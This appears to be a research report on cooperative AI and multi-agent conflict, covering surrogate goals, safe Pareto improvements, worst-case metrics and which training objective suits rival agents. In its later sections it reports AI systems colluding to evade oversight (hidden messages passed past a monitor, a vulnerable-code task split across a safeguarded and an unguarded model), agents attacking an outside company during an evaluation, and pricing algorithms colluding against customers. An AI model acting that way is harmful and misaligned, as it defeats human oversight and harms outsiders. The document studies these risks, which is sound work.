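If commitments take time to verify, both sides may also lock in incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on reducing the costs of conflict describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each system could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but its rival could exploit that promise by demanding more. A system designed to resist exploitation therefore has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

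Agents that can read each other's source code might still end up in conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments, but may also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat less harmful without making the agent more or less willing to give in. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Both threats cost Alice the same and are equally likely to succeed, so she loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

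Alice has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could create one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this changes how the agent behaves toward someone who ignores the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model was prompted first to detect a surrogate threat, then to translate it into an ordinary threat, and finally to respond, with no mention of surrogate goals in the last prompt. Fine-tuning a model to respond the same way to both kinds of threat worked about as well but had more side effects. When a scenario mentioned money burning without a threat, fine-tuning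 changed the model's responses by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step method.

These tests covered only the threatened agent's responses. Nobody played Alice, so the tests don't show whether a threatener would trust the arrangement or switch to the harmless threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced for players who send representatives to act for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that no player is worse off than under the original instructions, no matter how the representatives would have played the original game.

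Their main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so arming is always better than not arming. If both arm and demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

The countries can instead tell their representatives not to arm and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

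| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs, with armies | Payoffs the representatives are told to pursue | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands, and only the consequences of a clash change. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. Under the new instructions, each would average 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the new outcome is at least as good for both in every row.

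The argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the co-player does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterward.

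However, names can matter in practice. People often coordinate on an option because it stands out, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their second assumption may fail when such context affects play. They suggest recording relevant context separately from the game's actions and payoffs. The assumption would then either not apply to games with such context or require players to translate the context along with the actions. A language model that has read a lot about war might also respond differently to a real war than to a clash it has only been told to treat as a war.

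*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to pretend. In one version of Chicken, the players first choose symbolic moves, then carry out the action and payment agreed for that result. A collision now gives each player −2 instead of −9. If only the first player dares, the payoffs change from (5, 1) to (5, 3), and if neither does, they change from (3, 3) to (4, 4). Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the incentives stay the same and a collision is still the worst result. This works because the second player has another option that gives the first player 8, and the first player can pay part of that to the second.

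Another approach is to renegotiate after demands have clashed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that replace an inefficient result with one that is better for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines one AI system demanding half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If both had renegotiating programs, they could keep their demands but agree to fight for control without the device, which would make the conflict less destructive.

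None of these schemes makes an unfair outcome fairer. If Aliceland gets the desert under the old instructions, it still gets the desert under the new ones. The schemes can also encourage tougher bargaining, since a player with less to fear from a clash may demand more at the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes joining only with agents who would make the same demands if their co-player didn't take part. But a rival can still stay out of the scheme and bargain harder against those who join.

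Players may also disagree about which improvement to use. For example, Aliceland will prefer a version that lets it annex the desert peacefully after a clash, but Bobbesia will not. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can often still gain by accepting whichever improvement the other demands. This is the same problem the flexible agent faces, though with less at stake. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common but also tended to make it harder to choose among them.

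A further objection is that an improvement may be safe relative to the instructions players would otherwise have given without being better than some entirely different strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem.

### Average return and the worst outcomes

An agent that risks a severe loss can still have a high average return. Suppose one agent earns 3 points in 99% of its games and −50 in the remaining 1%, while another always earns 2. The first averages 2.97 − 0.50 = 2.47, so it ranks higher on average return. It would do so as long as the probability of the −50 loss stayed below 1/53, or about 1.9%.

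Measures that focus on the worst results rank the two agents differently. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In the risky agent's worst 5% of games, one fifth are disasters with a result of −50 and the rest are ordinary games with a result of 3, so its CVaR is (−50 + 4 × 3)/5 = −7.6.

| Measure | Risky agent | Steady agent |
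|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.47 | 2 |
| Fifth percentile | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −7.6 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −50 | 2 |
| Worst single result | −50 | 2 |

The fifth percentile doesn't reflect the disaster, because the agent still earns 3 at that point in the ranking. The worst single result does reflect it, but would be the same if the disaster happened once in a million games. CVaR depends on both the size and frequency of the disaster, but someone has to choose the share of outcomes it covers.

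Testers also need enough games to see a rare disaster. If it happens in 1% of games, a test of 100 games has a 37% chance of missing it, and testers need about 300 games for a 95% chance of seeing it. Searching for failures would be more efficient, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested adversarial training to find cases where cooperation breaks down. The search would have to target co-players that cause disaster for both sides, because an exploiter trained on its own return would normally avoid that outcome.

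Even a safe Pareto improvement can raise the average while leaving the players' worst result almost unchanged. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's versions of Chicken, the players always carry out an efficient outcome but sell an outsider the right to collect 24 points whenever both choose to dare. If each dares with probability 1/6, this right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. Selling it raises the pair's average total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. When both dare, the 24 points go to the outsider instead of being destroyed, but each player still ends up with −8.67, compared with −9 without the sale.

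Training an agent to avoid the worst outcomes can bring exploitation back. In the earlier threat example, suppose one refusal in a hundred leads to a loss of 50 points. Refusing then costs 0.5 points on average and 10 points on average in the worst 5% of cases. If a designer gives the worst cases a weight w between 0 and 1, and the average the rest, the agent should give in to any demand that costs less than

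(1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 10 = 0.5 + 9.5w

The more weight an agent puts on avoiding the worst cases, the more a rival that knows the weight can demand. The rival can extract up to half a point when the weight is zero and up to 5.25 points when it is one half.

The choice of weight affects people other than the agent's owner. A concession moves points from one owner to another, but a threat that is carried out destroys value and may hurt bystanders. If bystanders lose 500 points each time a threat is carried out, refusing to concede reduces everyone's combined return by 5.5 points on average, but the owner's by only 0.5. This is a reason not to let the owner alone decide the weight, and even more so not to leave it to an engineer who sets it unknowingly by training on average return. A regulator could take bystanders into account, but it would also have to consider that concessions encourage more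 threats.

If only one developer raises the weight its agent gives to the worst outcomes, that agent becomes easier to extort. The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested that developers coordinate on the standards their agents use in bargaining. Such standards could include a common weight on the worst outcomes. An agent that gave those outcomes the same weight when making threats as when receiving them would have less reason to commit to carrying out its threats.

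## Which objective matters for safety among powerful agents

A developer can train its own agents to maximize collective return, but it can't make its rivals do the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that methods that change all the agents' objectives or require them to use the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help if private, self-interested actors develop their agents independently. This is a reason not to use collective return as a training reward among rivals. A regulator could still use it as a score if it could find out everyone's rewards.

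Exploitable agents may also disappear from the market, because developers and users drop released systems that perform badly. Suppose results in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma decide which agents spread. If a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, the cooperators average 30x points and the defectors 10 + 40x, so the defectors do better at every x. If the cooperators play tit-for-tat instead, they average 9 + 21x and the defectors 10 + 4x, so the tit-for-tat players do better once x exceeds 1/17, about 6%.

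Competition doesn't reliably favor reciprocity, though. Once the defectors are gone, always-cooperate earns as much as tit-for-tat, so exploitable agents can spread again. Hammond and colleagues also warn that if developers select agents for outperforming others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, which could favor aggression and spite. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. This selection affected the models differently. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%.

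The third argument concerns the size of the losses. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) proposes research to prevent destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas between AI systems with effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or between people who use them. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. A modest shortfall in group reward would matter much less than such losses.

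Collective return counts losses from conflict, but resetting the game after each episode can make those losses look smaller than they would be in practice. Suppose group A earns the highest possible total in 99% of rounds and destroys everything in the other 1%, while group B always earns 95% of the highest total. If the game resets after every round, A averages 99% and ranks first. If the destruction is permanent, A's expected average over 100 rounds is only about 63%. Part of the objection to collective return is therefore about measuring it over short episodes in which nothing irreversible can happen.

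### Why capable agents might still fight

Intelligent agents might fight even though fighting wastes resources that they could have divided. Clifton gives three possible reasons, taken from the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war. The sides may be unable to commit to a settlement. They may have private information about their chances of winning, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may want something that they can't divide.

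Clifton considers the last explanation less plausible because of an example by Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and war costs each side c, so their expected payoffs from fighting are

pd − c and (1 − p)d − c

If two countries trust a simulator's estimate of p, the first country's chance of winning a war, they can award the whole territory by a lottery with the same odds. If the territory is worth d and each country would lose c by fighting, their expected payoffs from the lottery are pd and (1 − p)d, which is c more than each would get from war. With d = 10, p = 0.6 and c = 3, the lottery gives them 6 and 4, while war gives them 3 and 1. But the countries must agree on p, and the loser must hand over the territory, so the problems of private information and commitment remain.

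Clifton's 2021 account of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk adds false detections, incompatible commitments and a desire to harm others to the list of causes. Only that desire, or a lack of interest in finding agreements, would point to a failure of alignment, meaning that a system doesn't do what its owner wants. The other causes could lead to catastrophe even between aligned systems. Hammond and colleagues agree that alignment is not enough, even when the agents' objectives are very similar.

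Greater intelligence may not remove these causes. An agent's past behavior can fit many different models of what it wants, and bargaining gives it a reason to hide what it wants. Under one proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents would first agree on an explicit model of the game, including what each should believe about the other's private information, and then use a formal rule to reach agreement. Clifton acknowledges that this wouldn't prevent agents from making incompatible commitments.

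Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce failures among agents that share a goal, but they warn that conflict between agents with different goals may get worse as capabilities improve. They cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. Because these were older models in a simulation, the result is not a forecast, but it is a reason to test newer models.

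A world with one dominant AI system would have fewer powerful parties that could fight each other. Clifton accepts that such a world seems safer at first glance, at least once the system has become dominant. But he doubts the analysis is that simple, given the research on how the distribution of power affects the risk of war. Policies that concentrate AI capabilities could also contribute to an arms race.

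### Whether to work on conflict now

In his 2021 account for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton also gives a reason to think this work is tractable. Preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from AI. But he gives two counterarguments. The best way to make progress on catastrophic conflict may be to work on alignment and cooperation in general. And preventing conflict even when alignment has failed may be harder than preventing that failure.

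He still thinks the approach is worth trying, mainly because few people have explored it and they could learn a lot. That is a reasonable argument for exploratory research, but it gives little reason to expect the approach to work. The tradeoff between flexibility and exploitability described earlier makes success more doubtful.

In 2021, Clifton saw very little work on catastrophic failures of cooperation between aligned systems, although he noted that the problem was getting more attention. Funding has since increased. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partners launched a $10 million funding call (Hammond 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). The size of the call doesn't show how much will go to research on the worst conflicts rather than on cooperation in general.

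Clifton gives several reasons to work on the problem now, rather than leave it to later AI systems as some people would. Clifton agrees that those systems will probably be better at solving it, but alignment may fail before they can help. If the first powerful systems are aligned, they'll have to bargain over the design of their successors and could lock in a bad way of bargaining. Developers may also move to very capable systems too quickly to get help from intermediate ones, or the successors may face so much competition that they have little time to think. These reasons support learning enough now to avoid irreversible mistakes, but they don't show that researchers need a complete theory of bargaining first.

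How much priority the work deserves also depends on values. Clifton considers the case for prioritizing it clearest for people whose main concern is preventing extreme suffering. Others also have reason to care, because conflict could cause human extinction or waste much of civilization's resources.

### Critch's assessment and the replies

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) is more skeptical about multi-agent research. He scored ten areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction or worse. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got 2 out of 10. Accountability and interpretability, which aims to make AI systems' reasoning understandable, each got 8. He called the scores entirely subjective.

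Critch expected companies to use multi-agent methods mainly to deploy fleets of machines that interact rapidly and might endanger society. He thought the most helpful projects were seeking cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, because they could prevent conflicts that harm people as collateral damage. This goal is close to the second objective, resisting exploitation. But he worried that even these projects could help machines cooperate or collude in ways that exclude humans. People might then gradually lose their place to machines that cooperate better and faster.

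In the comments on Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much new research of this kind society would need once individual systems did what their owners wanted. Companies and governments could use such systems, and agents representing different people could interact through markets and democracies. He preferred to improve those institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He also said he would have ranked the research areas, including multi-agent reinforcement learning, differently, though he hadn't yet thought deeply about it.

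Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier and could speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted systems whose workings are transparent and whose benefits and fairness others can verify, so that people have less to fight over. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested that experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging kind of coordination early enough for a new regulation to prevent it.

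The main disagreement is over how well courts, markets and governments would cope with AI agents. Research on the agents' own bargaining adds less if these institutions can keep up, but if agents act faster than institutions can respond, more depends on how they behave without supervision. The low score also doesn't settle the choice between the two objectives, because Critch was comparing whole research fields and singled out separately trained agents as the most useful part of this field.

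### The incentive objection

Critch gave an even lower score, 1 out of 10, to research on making AI reliable under changing conditions. One reason was that companies need reliable products, so they have plenty of incentive to do this work themselves. The same argument applies to exploitation, although Critch doesn't say so. A company whose purchasing agent keeps overpaying a rival's sales agent loses its own money, and it will want to fix the problem whether or not safety researchers help.

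When an agent refrains from exploiting others, by contrast, the benefits go to them and not to its owner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator earns its owner 2 points a round less than it would by defecting, while the co-player gets 3 points instead of 0. The owner gets nothing in return, because an unconditional cooperator never retaliates. Hammond and colleagues write that deploying agents that exploit others, by making credible threats or learning their weaknesses, could bring "huge advantages". They also expect private actors to do too little about many multi-agent risks unless those actors agree on common rules.

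Harm to bystanders is probably even more neglected. Critch argues that harm is easier to deal with legally when one party is clearly responsible than when several cause it together. Agents busy responding to one another also have less capacity to consider outsiders. The Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* presents harm to outsiders as the most likely route to existential risk.

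Research on resisting exploitation could bring dangerous agents to market sooner. In his exchange with Christiano, Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a required level of reliability, so better reliability research mainly leads to an earlier release. Christiano thought that companies weigh several qualities together. If they require a certain total of reliability and speed, for example, better reliability research leads them to release more reliable but slower systems. If the same reasoning applies to exploitation, research on resisting it looks much less useful for safety under Critch's assumption than under Christiano's.

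Private incentives may still fall short. In the experiments described earlier, small models learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano with false claims. This might only mean that few customers had yet used these models to negotiate with rivals. But developers who act alone may also choose crude protection, such as an agent that refuses every offer from a stranger, which keeps the owner's money safe but gives up the gains from cooperation. Hammond and colleagues similarly consider vengefulness a cruder way to sustain cooperation than carefully calibrated punishment.

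Protecting one agent from exploitation can also benefit others, because developers have less reason to build exploitative agents when exploitation isn't profitable. Work on resistance therefore has some public value, but the safety case is stronger for work on restraint and on avoiding destructive conflict. This ranking is an inference from who benefits and who pays, not from data on what developers spend on each part of the second objective.

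### When one operator runs all the agents

Collective return fits best when the same person or company owns every agent. Hammond and colleagues consider common ownership perhaps the most likely way for AI agents to end up with identical goals. The owner may use several agents because a task has separate parts or is too much for one agent, or so that others can take over when one fails. The usual problem is miscoordination, where the agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible ways of reaching it.

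Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one to follow US driving rules, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and the other to follow an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Each specialized model might have done well with a copy of itself, so the problem could have gone undetected in self-play. An operator can look for such failures by measuring collective return in cross-play, such as between older and newer versions of an agent. Testing against a trained exploiter would be less useful here unless outsiders can enter the system or take over one of its agents.

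### Harm to people outside the game

Even when collective return suits the owner, it leaves out effects on anyone outside the game. In 2017, many German gas stations began using pricing algorithms. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, the stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 9% across all markets with competition and by 28% in markets with two stations. The results strongly suggest that the algorithms learned to collude, cooperating at the expense of the stations' customers.

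Suppose two stations each earn 100 from selling fuel, and a higher margin raises this to 128 without changing how much drivers buy. The stations' collective return rises from 200 to 256, and drivers pay 56 more. Resisting exploitation, if applied only to the stations, doesn't account for the harm to drivers either, because the stations willingly cooperate to avoid a price war and neither exploits the other. Reciprocity could even help keep prices high, since a station that matches a rival's price cut takes away the rival's reason to make one.

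Including drivers in the sum isn't enough, because the stations gain 56 and the drivers lose 56, leaving the total at 200. The total would fall only if higher prices led some drivers to buy less fuel. Evaluators would have to report the drivers' losses separately or give them more weight than the stations' gains.

Collusion could also undermine AI safety methods, many of which use one AI system to check another and depend on the two not cooperating against the people in charge. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time. In another test, an attacker split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. The attacker succeeded 43% of the time with both models and less than 3% of the time with either one alone. The models needed no shared goal,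 because the attacker combined their abilities.

When the survey appeared in February 2025, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary for general readers, stated that most of the dynamics it covered had not yet emerged. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents worked together effectively and harmed a company outside their group.

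*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents can't predict collusion or failures that spread between agents. Testing agents in groups would help, but evaluators would still have to decide which cooperation is harmful. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in markets, calls that decision an open challenge. It cites a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues (2026) of human measures against collusion, such as sanctions, audits and leniency for those who report it. These measures are harder to apply to agents that can change identity or adapt to the rules.

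### Developing the safer skills first

The same skill can serve cooperation and coercion. Understanding others can help an agent find agreements they will accept, but it can also help the agent deceive them. An agent that can commit itself can keep a peace agreement or make a threat believable. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare, an approach they called "differential progress".

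The Cooperative AI Foundation has made differential progress one of its funding principles, but it has also called for research on how far such progress is possible. For 2025–2026, it granted Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways to measure coercive capabilities in AI. She also has to deal with the overlap between coercive and cooperative capabilities, because more credible commitments help with both.

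The methods covered earlier suggest that researchers can't sort every technique into safe or dangerous. Opponent shaping can produce extortion or reciprocity, depending on the training partners. Safe Pareto improvements are more plausibly differential progress because, under their assumptions, neither player ends up worse off. But they may encourage tougher bargaining, and the guarantee covers only the players. For example, two companies could use such a scheme to settle a dispute over dividing a cartel's profits, and their customers would be no better off.

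Hammond and colleagues suggest working on agents' dispositions as well as their skills. Developers might change training data or methods to reduce vengefulness or the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. This could make an agent less likely to start a conflict without making it better at threats. The protection would be weak if developers gained an advantage by training for aggression, which brings back the incentive problem.

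### Fitting the objective to the setting

Agents will also deal with people and with weaker AI systems, which often can't detect exploitation or respond to it. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This helps the user but hurts the restaurants and other diners. The restaurants can't easily teach the assistant to stop, so reciprocity gives them little protection. Even agents trained to reciprocate can take more than their share from unconditional cooperators.

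In this setting, giving some weight to the other party's reward makes more sense than it does between rivals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a weight above 0.4 makes cooperating with a cooperator the better choice but leaves the agent open to exploitation by defectors. A designer could apply such a weight only while the other party cooperates, and otherwise have the agent protect its owner in a limited way, such as by ending the transaction. Punishment would be risky, because a person who makes a mistake can look like a defector.

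The following table matches objectives, methods and metrics to the three settings. The matches are inferences from the arguments and experiments above, and nobody has tested them as a complete scheme.

| Setting | Fitting objective | Method | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator runs all the agents | Maximize collective return within limits on harm to outsiders | Shared reward, with training among different versions of the agents | Collective return in self-play and cross-play, with outsiders' losses reported separately |
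| Rival developers build the agents | Cooperate with willing partners, resist exploitation and avoid the worst conflicts | Reciprocal policies, several acceptable bargaining norms and safe Pareto improvements | Return with independently trained partners and against trained exploiters, plus the average of the worst joint outcomes and outsiders' losses |
| Agents face humans or weaker systems | Serve the owner without exploiting those who can't retaliate | Weight on the other party's reward, limited self-protection and outside rules | The other party's return compared with a fair split, plus rates of deception and coercion |

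A single system can belong to all three rows. A delivery company's robots may share one owner, compete with another company's robots for space at a loading dock, and pass pedestrians on the way. The company can train them to plan routes by maximizing their joint return. At the dock they need to bargain with machines whose rewards the company doesn't control, and on the sidewalk they should give way to pedestrians, even if pedestrians have no way to penalize them for refusing.
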